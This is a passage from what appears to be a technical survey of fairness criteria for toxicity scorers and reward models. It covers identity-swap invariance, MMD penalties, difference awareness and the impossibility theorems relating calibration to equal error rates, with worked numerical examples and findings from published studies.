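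Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on tied pairs to reduce their preference for superficial features such as length and formatting. They paired two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither was useful, and labelled the pair a tie. A model trained only on ties might become insensitive to quality, so they also had a language model make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and labelled those pairs with a clear winner. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 per cent, with the largest gains in its safety category. They didn't test the method on identity. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) does cover demographic groups, and includes counterfactual fairness among its constraints on reward-model training.

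### A penalty that needs no swapped copies

Developers often cannot produce a good copy of a text with the identity swapped, but Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant classifier's scores should follow in ordinary data. The scores should have the same distribution for every identity group, either across all texts or among texts with the same label, depending on the causal structure of the data. A developer can penalise departures from this pattern using only a record of which group each text concerns.

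Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose *Beyond Reward Hacking* applies invariance to reward models, built what they call a causal reward model on this principle. It measures the distance between two groups' distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen class can find. Unlike a comparison of average rewards, this also registers differences in spread or shape. With the data sorted into bins, they add this penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

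λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD( P_m(r), P_{m′}(r) ),

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. (Their explanation applies the penalty to the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, but the final formula applies it to the rewards.) An "unconditional" version compares all the texts in each bin, while a "conditional" version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected responses with rejected ones.

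For their discrimination experiment, they took the 35,567 examples in Anthropic's preference data that contained demographic words and sorted them into 60 bins. They trained reward models with and without the penalty, and used each to train a policy built on Llama 3 8B. The policies answered questions such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions stated these attributes and others only implied them. The figures are statistical estimates of how much the attributes affected the decisions, so lower is better.

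| Policy | Stated attributes, average | Implied gender | Implied race | Implied age | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The unconditional penalty halved the overall figure, and GPT-4o rated the policies' answers to ordinary prompts about as useful as before. However, much of the improvement came from a smaller effect of age. The effect of implied race barely fell, and the conditional penalty made the effect of implied gender worse. Because the experiment measured the policies' decisions, it is unclear how far the reward models themselves would pass a swap test.

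Scores with matching distributions across groups may still change when the identity is swapped, because matching distributions is weaker than invariance. A scorer could rate some texts about a group too high and others too low, and still have the right distribution. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The unconditional penalty can also be too strict, because it favours demographic parity and so would push even a perfect scorer in our running example towards mistakes. Veitch and colleagues accept that their method discards useful information when the rest of the text is correlated with Z.

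### When the identity changes the meaning

Some texts ought to get a different score after a swap. Garg and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment about "black power", a slogan of the civil rights era, which would probably become toxic if it referred to "white power", a white supremacist slogan. Similarly, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. A text is identity-dependent if changing the identity in it changes how harmful or correct it is. Forcing equal scores on such pairs would either excuse abuse of the more vulnerable group or penalise harmless text about the other group.

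Leaving identity-dependent texts out of Φ(x) doesn't guarantee that the scorer will treat them differently from the texts it is penalized on. Garg and colleagues reasoned that harmless comments are seldom identity-dependent, so they also trained a version that applied the penalty only to harmless comments. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had come to represent the identity words in nearly the same way wherever they appeared.

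Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, chose the swaps more carefully. A hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries keeps its meaning if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but not if it is replaced with "women". Their method computes the probability of each version with a language model, GPT-2, and keeps a swapped copy only if it is at least as probable as the original. A sentence that depends on a stereotype about one group usually becomes less probable when another group is named, so the method drops those copies.

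They tested this on hate speech classifiers trained on about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab. Logit pairing on every swap of a non-hateful post lowered the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 73.3 to 70.0, while pairing on only the filtered swaps left it at 73.3. The spread in false positive rates between groups, measured on harmless newspaper sentences, rose from 6.6 to 7.7 with all the swaps and fell to 2.4 with the filtered ones. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the filtered swaps raised the F1 score from 78.5 to 82.0.

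So careful selection seems to avoid most of the loss of accuracy, but whether it selects the right swaps is less certain. When annotators (who also wrote the paper) chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, they agreed with the method only 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Probability also doesn't measure harm. "White power" is a familiar phrase, so a language model might well assign it as high a probability as "black power", and the method would keep the swap. A more direct approach is to label each pair by whether the identity matters to the task, as Demir and colleagues do.

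### When unequal treatment is correct

Labelling pairs requires a person or model to recognise when groups should be treated differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models do this. They found that 32 of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed could be solved by treating every group identically. Yet in many cases identical treatment gives the wrong answer. For example, American law has made men but not women subject to the draft. A shop that bans headwear for staff may refuse an applicant's request to wear a baseball cap, but it has to consider an exception for a hijab.

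Judgements of harm can depend on identity in the same way. In one question from Wang, Phan and colleagues, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair come into a lawyer's office, and the model must decide which of them it would be more harmful to assume couldn't understand the discussion. The researchers choose the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption repeats a stereotype about disabled people. For the same reason, they consider it worse to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume it of an atheist. They recognise that this is a value judgement and that other people may reasonably prefer different values.

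Their test has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. Let A be the number of questions of the differing kind on which the model picks the right group, and let W be the number of the other kind on which it wrongly picks a group instead of answering "equal". The two measures are

DiffAware = A / 1,000 and CtxtAware = A / (A + W).

A model that always picked the more stereotyped group would have a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. A harm scorer that passed every swap test would rate both versions of every question equally harmful, so its DiffAware would be 0, below the 1/3 it could get by guessing.

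In late 2024 the researchers tested ten models. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would answer that neither sex was once it was told to be fair. Training a reward model to be invariant on all text could plausibly have a similar effect, although the researchers didn't test reward models.

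More recent work suggests that the models often have the ability but don't use it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including some released in 2026, on the four parts of the benchmark that involve values. They suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out whether a difference matters. They therefore had each model first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer the question based on that decision. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, even though one of the competing methods used example questions from the test itself.

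A developer could organise safety scoring the same way, by first deciding whether a text is identity-dependent and then requiring invariance only for texts that are not. But errors in the first decision would matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes moved their bias towards equal treatment into the first step, and that correcting that step didn't always improve the final answer. Someone could also misuse the exemption in the other direction, by calling "I am a gay man" identity-dependent to excuse a scorer that rates it higher than "I am a straight man". To justify an exemption, a developer should have to explain why the swap changes the harm, as one can for "white power", and not just show that annotators scored the two versions differently.

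### What a word swap leaves out

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the writer's identity matters and may not be in the text. A gay man who calls himself by a slur is usually not being hateful, while a stranger who writes the same words may be. A scorer given only the text must give both posts the same score. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five language models on short posts with LGBTQ slurs. On posts by members of the group the slur refers to, the models' precision was at most 0.4, so at least six in ten of the posts they flagged were harmless.

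This is compatible with a version of invariance that applies to the groups named in a text but not to its author. A reward model usually sees the prompt as well as the response, and if a user mentions being gay and asks for help with a post that uses a reclaimed slur, the reward should depend on what the user has said. Requiring the same reward whatever the user's stated identity would rule out the distinction that matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmark does not cover reclaimed slurs, so its results do not show how well models handle them.

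Even for groups named in the text, changing one word may not be enough. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, points out that replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" in "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" puts a statue of Vishnu in a church. In "He and his friends", changing only one pronoun produces bad grammar. Lohia's method changes linked words together, so that "She is going to church" can become "He is going to temple", and uses a grammar checker and language models to discard unrealistic results. Blindness has the same weakness, since hiding the word "Christian" leaves related words such as "church" in the text.

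Words linked to an identity can act as proxies for it, as red cars do in Kusner's example. Kusner's definition changes the identity and everything that depends on it, while a word swap holds the rest of the text fixed. A scorer could therefore treat "Christian" and "Jewish" identically, penalise every mention of a synagogue, and still pass the word-swap test. Garg and colleagues see an advantage in this narrower test, because it is clear what it means to replace a word in a sentence. By contrast, many social scientists doubt that it makes sense to ask what a particular person would have been like as a member of another race, since race shapes so much of a person's life.

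That is a good defence of the swap as a test for the groups a text names, but someone still has to judge which other words should change. More generally, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that counterfactual fairness means nothing until we choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to ours.

Swapping one word does not change a text's dialect. Software can rewrite the whole text in another dialect, but a low score for the new version may then reflect clumsy writing, as it may have in the RewardBench test. Pairs written by people who speak both dialects would make a better test, but they are expensive to collect. Training with an MMD penalty does not require pairs, only a dialect label for each text. However, people who write in different dialects may also write about different topics,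 and the penalty does not separate differences in topic from differences in dialect.

### Deleting the identity

A scorer can treat all groups alike and still penalise every mention of a group. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the harm score of any comment that names a religion. "My neighbour is a Muslim baker" and "My neighbour is a Christian baker" get the same score, so the scorer passes the swap test. "My neighbour is a baker" scores 0.3 lower. A policy trained to lower the harm score will learn to leave religion out.

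Some of Garg and colleagues' classifiers gave nearly the same score when the identity was swapped. The table gives their scores for five harmless sentences, each of which completes "Some people are" with the word at the head of the column. "Christian" was not on the list used in training.

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
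| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The blind classifier gave the sentences with the four listed identities the same score, high enough to flag all four at a threshold of 0.5. It had learned to associate their shared marker with toxicity, and scored the marker alone at 0.54. "Some people are Christian", which the classifier processed with an ordinary word instead of the marker, scored only 0.16. Logit pairing did much better, with scores of about 0.14 throughout, but it also raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02, so a method can achieve invariance partly by penalizing more groups.

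Kumar's retrained reward model had a similar fault, since it came to prefer answers that stated no identity. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to separate necessary from extraneous information. That seems reasonable for legal advice, since few good answers begin by stating the adviser's gender. But the same preference would be a serious fault in a model that scored love stories, if a user had asked for one about two women.

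A deletion test would reveal the problem. Let x₀ be a copy of a text x with the identity removed, or replaced by something neutral if the sentence needs a word there ("Some people are tall"). The deletion gap is S(x) − S(x₀), where S is the harm score. A positive gap means that mentioning the identity raises the harm score. Developers should report the average signed gap for each group over harmless texts. For a pairwise reward model, they should compare the two versions under the same prompt.

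A small deletion gap also limits the swap gap. If x and x′ differ only in the identity they name, and x₀ is the same text without it, then

| S(x) − S(x′) | ≤ | S(x) − S(x₀) | + | S(x′) − S(x₀) |.

If naming either identity gives the same score as naming none, swapping the two can't change the score. The reverse does not hold, as the blind classifier shows.

The deletion test can't fully replace the swap test, though, because deleting an identity changes a text's meaning more often than swapping it does. For example, "Gay people should not be allowed to teach" becomes "People should not be allowed to teach", which is odd but not hateful. Developers therefore need swaps for harmful text, to check that abuse of one group scores as high as the same abuse of another, although the deletion test is stricter for harmless text.

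Training can also compare a text with a copy that has the identity word deleted. In Garg and colleagues' loss, Φ(x) can be any set of copies that ought to have the same score, so a developer could include such a copy for each harmless text. The original experiments only swapped identity words for each other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only examples that contained demographic words, so their penalty also never compared text about a group with text that named no group.

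## Why the criteria conflict

Each of the three criteria rests on a reasonable argument, but with most real data no scorer can meet all of them. Researchers ran into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The dispute returned in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label from the COMPAS risk scores. The maker of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both claims were correct, and two proofs soon showed how that was possible.

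### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues require a scorer to be calibrated within each group, to give harmless comments the same average score across groups, and to do the same for harmful comments. They prove that a scorer can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates of harmful comments.

The proof is short. Take a group of N comments, μ of which are harmful. If the scores are calibrated and 50 comments score 0.4, then 20 of those comments are harmful, and their scores also add up to 20. The same holds at every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to μ. Now let x be the average score of the harmless comments and y the average score of the harmful ones. Then

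(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

Equal averages mean that x and y are the same for both groups. In our running example they would have to satisfy

700x + 300y = 300 for group A, and 900x + 100y = 100 for group B.

The equation for A gives x = (3/7)(1 − y), and the one for B gives x = (1/9)(1 − y). Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every harmful comment scores 1 and every harmless one scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and an imperfect scorer could satisfy both.

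The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human moderators as much as to any future model. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a scorer can almost meet all of them only if it is almost perfect or the groups' base rates are almost equal.

Demographic parity, which some penalties on reward models encourage, also conflicts with the other criteria. It requires both groups to have the same average score, but calibration requires each group's average to equal its base rate, which is 0.30 for one group and 0.10 for the other in our example. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same average score x for harmless comments and y for harmful ones, so their overall averages are 0.7x + 0.3y and 0.9x + 0.1y. These are equal only if x = y, which means the scorer gives harmful comments the same average score as harmless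 ones. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

There is also a proof that no finite list of comparisons between groups can certify a model as fair, because the groups' data always differ in some way the list does not cover. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a difference in the data, such as comments about two groups covering different subjects, is not necessarily evidence of unfair treatment.

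### How large the conflict is

The theorem doesn't say how far a given scorer must fall short. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an exact answer for any score that is calibrated over all texts together:

C + w₀b₀ + w₁b₁ = (Brier score) × [ P(A | harmful) − P(A | harmless) ].

b₀ is the average score of harmless comments about A minus that of harmless comments about B, and b₁ is the same difference for harmful comments. C is a weighted sum of the differences in calibration, where the difference at each score is the share of comments about A that are harmful minus the share of comments about B that are. The weights are largest at scores where comments are common and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

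We can check this on the multicalibrated scorer from earlier, which gives 0.55 to comments with an insult and 0.05 to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.1075. Group A accounts for 75 per cent of the harmful comments and about 44 per cent of the harmless ones, so the budget is 0.1075 × 0.3125, or 0.0336. The scorer is calibrated within both groups, so C is zero.

| | Average for A | Average for B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
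|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 0.211 | 0.075 | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.0267 |
| Harmful comments | 0.508 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.0375 | 0.0069 |

The contributions add up to 0.0336, as expected. If a developer removed both differences without changing the Brier score, the whole 0.0336 would come from miscalibration. Only a more accurate scorer reduces the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and the total grew because the models became less accurate.

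The identity is a flawed measure of fairness because gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be zero even when two gaps are large.

### The conflict after a threshold

Moderators often use flags instead of scores. For flags, the natural counterpart of calibration is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged texts that are harmful. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that equal PPVs conflict with equal error rates.

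Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. Of all the group's comments, a share p(1 − FNR) are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − p)FPR are harmless and flagged. Among flagged comments, the ratio of harmless to harmful is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p)FPR / [ p(1 − FNR) ] = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

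If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ. In our example, p/(1 − p) is 3/7 for A and 1/9 for B. Both scorers in the table miss 20 per cent of the harmful comments about each group, but one has equal PPVs across the groups and the other has equal false positive rates.

| | Equal PPV: A | Equal PPV: B | Equal FPR: A | Equal FPR: B |
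|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 60 of 700 | 20 of 900 | 35 of 700 | 45 of 900 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% | 5% | 5% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 87% | 64% |

With equal PPVs, the scorer is almost four times as likely to flag a harmless comment about A as one about B. With equal error rates, more than a third of the flags on comments about B are wrong.

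In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which widens the gap to roughly the near doubling that ProPublica reported.

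### Giving up part of a criterion

A developer might keep calibration and require only one kind of equality between groups, an option that *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes. Rearranging the equation from Kleinberg's proof gives (N − μ)x = μ(1 − y). The left side is the total score of the harmless comments, and the right side is the total amount by which the harmful comments' scores fall short of 1. For a calibrated scorer, the two kinds of error therefore rise and fall together within a group, and a developer who equalizes one across groups can't equalize the other. In our example, if harmless comments had the same average score in both groups, the average shortfall from 1 for harmful comments would be almost four times as large for B as for A.

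If the developer already has the best available scorer for each group, the only way to match an error is to make the scorer worse for the better-served group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. For a random share α of that group's texts, the scorer ignores the text and returns the group's base rate, which preserves calibration. The share is

α = (worse group's error − better group's error) / (error of the base-rate score − better group's error),

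where the base-rate score is the one for the better-served group.

Suppose we want harmful comments to have the same average score in both groups. Under the multicalibrated scorer, their average falls short of 1 by 0.492 for A and 0.675 for B, so the scorer does better on A. Giving every comment about A the group's base rate of 0.30 as its score would raise A's shortfall to 0.70. To match B's shortfall, we would have to give that score to a share α = (0.675 − 0.492) / (0.70 − 0.492), or 88 per cent, of comments about A, regardless of content. The average score of harmless comments about A would then rise from 0.21 to 0.29, while B's stayed at 0.075.

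This scorer cannot instead match the average scores of harmless comments about A and B. Even if it scored every comment about B at the base rate of 0.10, the harmless ones would average 0.10, below the 0.21 for A.

Pleiss and colleagues met the same problem with COMPAS, where no amount of withholding could equalize the average scores of people who did not reoffend between groups. On income data, matching one error rate for men and women widened the gap in the other. Matching did little harm only on data about heart patients, where the groups were already nearly equal on the chosen measure. Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it helps nobody and ignores the information of people chosen at random. They prove that no other method that keeps calibration and matches the chosen error rate makes fewer mistakes. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either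 calibration or equal error rates.

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) found a compromise that gives up less, by calibrating the scores but equalising the errors only in the decisions. Calibration doesn't require equal PPVs, because a PPV averages over everything above the threshold. If flagged comments about A all score 0.9 and flagged comments about B all score 0.6, calibrated scores give PPVs of 0.9 and 0.6. A calibrated score can produce a given set of flags whenever, in each group, the share of harmful texts is at or above the threshold among flagged texts and below it among the others.

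The scorer with equal error rates in the table above passes this test at a threshold of 0.5. Among comments about A, 87 per cent of those it flags and 8 per cent of those it doesn't flag are harmful. For B, the figures are 64 and 2 per cent. If each comment's score is the figure for its group and flag status, the scores are calibrated within both groups, and the threshold still produces equal error rates. At a threshold of 0.7, the error rates would differ because no comment about B would be flagged.

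Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. This doesn't contradict Pleiss and colleagues, who were trying to equalise the average scores, not the labels.

In the four scores above, harmless comments about A average 0.12 and those about B average 0.05, so a training reward that subtracts the score would penalise harmless text about A more than twice as much, even though the false positive rates are equal. The scores also depend directly on identity. Changing A to B in a flagged comment lowers its score from 0.87 to 0.64, though it stays flagged.

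Another way around the theorem is to grade harm instead of treating it as yes or no. Suppose people rate harm from 0 to 3, and a scorer can only tell the lower two grades from the upper two. It gives 0.5 to comments graded 0 or 1 and 2.5 to comments graded 2 or 3, so comments of the same grade always get the same score. If each group's comments divide evenly within each pair of grades, each score also matches the average harm of the comments that receive it in both groups. This works even if A has three times as many comments in the upper grades. But the scorer must never confuse a 1 with a 2, which is hard for a scorer that can't tell a 2 from a 3. Elzayn and Goldin, who give a similar example, prove that the impossibility returns if one group becomes steadily more common as harm rises and the scorer's average never rises faster than the harm itself.

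The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who adjust their behaviour to a decision rule, and constructs rules that achieve both equal error rates and equal PPVs. A policy's output also changes in response to a scorer during training, but ordinary reward training does not steer the base rates towards the values such a rule would need.

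### Swap-invariance guarantees neither

A scorer that ignores identity can fail both of the other criteria. Suppose such a scorer gives 0.5 to any comment with an insult and 0.1 to any other, and we test it on ten comments about group A and ten about group B. The insults about A are mostly meant seriously, while those about B are mostly banter between friends, which the scorer can't distinguish from serious insults.

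| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments with an insult | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Harmful comments without one | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Harmless comments flagged at 0.4 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Harmful comments missed at 0.4 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

The scorer gives a comment the same score whether it names group A or group B, so it passes every swap test. But a comment scored 0.5 has an 80 per cent chance of being harmful if it names A and a 20 per cent chance if it names B, and the false positive and false negative rates also differ between the groups. These differences can arise even when no comment's harmfulness depends on the group it names, since banter about B would still be banter if it named A. They arise because the scorer does not use all the relevant information in the comments.

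The other criteria don't guarantee invariance either. The base-rate score is calibrated, but it changes with every identity swap. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that satisfies equalized odds and fails just as badly. In their example, two identities appear in entirely different kinds of sentence. The classifier is right about every sentence in the data but wrong whenever one identity is put into the other's sentences. Error rates measured on the data can't detect this failure because the data contains no such sentences.

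Even so, a scorer can be both invariant and calibrated when base rates are unequal, as the multicalibrated scorer is. The two criteria conflict when identity still helps predict harm after the scorer has accounted for everything else in its input. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that invariance can amount to calibration, equalized odds or demographic parity, depending on how the data arose.

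### What carries over to pairwise rewards

The theorems concern probabilities, so with a Bradley–Terry model we have to apply them to its preference probabilities, not to single rewards. The outcome is now whether annotators prefer the first response in a pair. (Developers who need calibrated confidence in a single response, for instance to block unsafe answers, have to add a separate calibration step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).)

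If the responses are in random order, annotators prefer the first one half the time in every group, so all the base rates are one half and the strict impossibility no longer holds. The equal base rates are partly a result of the ordering. Suppose that exactly one response in each pair names a group, and annotators prefer that response in 40 per cent of pairs for group A and 50 per cent for group B. If we always list it first, the base rates are 40 and 50 per cent and the theorem applies again, even though the rewards and the annotators' choices are the same. Random order fits best when the group label applies to the whole pair, such as when it describes who wrote the prompt.

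Even then, a conflict remains if one group's preferences are harder to predict. Suppose the model's calibrated probabilities are always 0.9 or 0.1 for pairs from one group, and 0.7 or 0.3 for pairs from another, with each value equally common. In the first group, 90 per cent of the pairs in which annotators prefer the first response have a probability of 0.9, and the remaining 10 per cent have 0.1. The average over those pairs is

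0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

In the second group, the average for pairs in which annotators prefer the first response is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. For pairs in which they prefer the second response, the average is 0.18 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. The two gaps between the groups are equal and opposite, so they cancel in Elzayn and Goldin's identity, whose right-hand side is zero when the order is random. The model also picks the wrong response in 10 per cent of pairs from the first group and 30 per cent from the second.

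In general, when the base rate is one half, the average for a calibrated model is ½ + 2V, where V is the variance of its probabilities. The averages match if the variance is the same in both groups, which is possible even for an imperfect model. When the variances differ, the developer again has to give something up. Withholding information as Pleiss and colleagues propose would mean replacing 75 per cent of the first group's probabilities with 0.5. Both responses in those pairs would then get the same reward, so comparing them would provide no training signal.

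Whether a developer can avoid this choice depends on why the preferences are hard to predict. Mire and colleagues suggest that their reward models did worse on African American Language because preference datasets contain too little of it. More data might close such a gap. But if annotators split 70 to 30 over which response is better, then 0.7 is the right probability for the majority's choice, and raising it to 0.9 would make the model overconfident.

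Some criteria for pairs don't require calibration. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) proposes that a model should rank pairs from each group with equal accuracy, so a model with error rates of 10 and 30 per cent would fail. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* always lists the preferred response first and requires its average probability to be the same for every group. The paper calls this demographic parity, but because the preferred response always comes first, the criterion compares how confident the model is in the annotators' choice. Our calibrated model would fail because its average probabilities are 0.82 for one group and 0.58 for the other. The paper says that its method makes reward models both calibrated and fair. On census data about employment, the method cut the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007, while calibration error fell slightly, from 0.115 to 0.105. However,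 those calibration figures cover all the data together, so they don't show that the model was calibrated within each group.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, takes the opposite approach. It defines a judge's bias on a group as the largest gap, in any confidence band, between the judge's confidence and how often people agree with it. By this definition our model has no bias, even though it makes three times as many mistakes for one group. Reward models are often miscalibrated anyway. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that better-calibrated models also tended to score higher on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the usual benchmark. The link was among the strongest in the safety category, but they did not compare identity groups.

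Invariance also needs a different form for pairs. Demir and colleagues scored the same responses under prompts that differed only in a stated race or gender that had no bearing on the answer. The reward was about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male version. This constant cancels when training compares responses to one prompt. But the reward model also gave responses a bonus under the version of the prompt they were written for, and that does not cancel. Training would therefore encourage the policy to tailor its answers to race and gender where neither is relevant. A useful swap test should allow the constant and catch the bonus, so it should compare reward gaps: for any two responses y₁ and y₂, and prompts x and x′ that differ only in identity,

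r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂).

This condition conflicts with calibration whenever annotators' choices depend on the stated identity. If they prefer y₁ in 90 per cent of cases under x and 70 per cent under x′, an invariant model still has to give both the same probability. A probability of 80 per cent would be too low for x and too high for x′.

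## How the training data became skewed, and which criterion follows

When annotators' choices depend on identity, an invariant reward model and a calibrated one give different scores, and which one is wrong depends partly on the annotators. Calibration and error rates both compare a scorer with labels, which we have so far assumed to be right. If raters misjudge harmless text about a group, or the developer has collected an unusual amount of abuse about it, a scorer can pass both checks and still be unfair.

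### Raters who misread a dialect

The best-known evidence of wrong labels comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. They used software to estimate from the words how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

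Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

The correlation doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, because the tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives their answers for the tweets in African American English.

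| What the workers considered | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in every condition, so the ratings depended on what the workers had in mind about the author. The experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. But some of the original judgements look like misreadings. Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

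Raters' attitudes also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links raters' racist beliefs to marking posts in African American English as racist. Raters with such beliefs were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation. The same raters can therefore add both false positives and false negatives.

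Wrong labels may not explain the whole correlation. The researchers who built the smaller collection searched for tweets using 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and only 17 per cent of the tweets they gathered were labelled neither hateful nor offensive. If some of those terms are everyday words in African American English, the search itself would have linked the dialect to offensive language. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier may learn and amplify such a link even when every label is correct.

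### Base rates in news comments

Civil Comments, a public dataset of 1.8 million comments on news articles, gives a better idea of how base rates differ between groups named in a text. Up to ten people rated each comment, and researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which makes 8 per cent of the comments toxic. Borkan and colleagues, who released the data, report toxicity rates for comments that mention particular identities, as does *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019).

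| Identity mentioned | Toxic, per Borkan and colleagues | Toxic, per Vaidya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 28.4% | 19.0% |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% | – |
| Transgender | 21.3% | – |
| Black | – | 19.7% |
| White | – | 17.8% |
| Muslim | – | 14.9% |
| Male | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Jewish | – | 10.3% |
| Female | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Christian | – | 5.6% |

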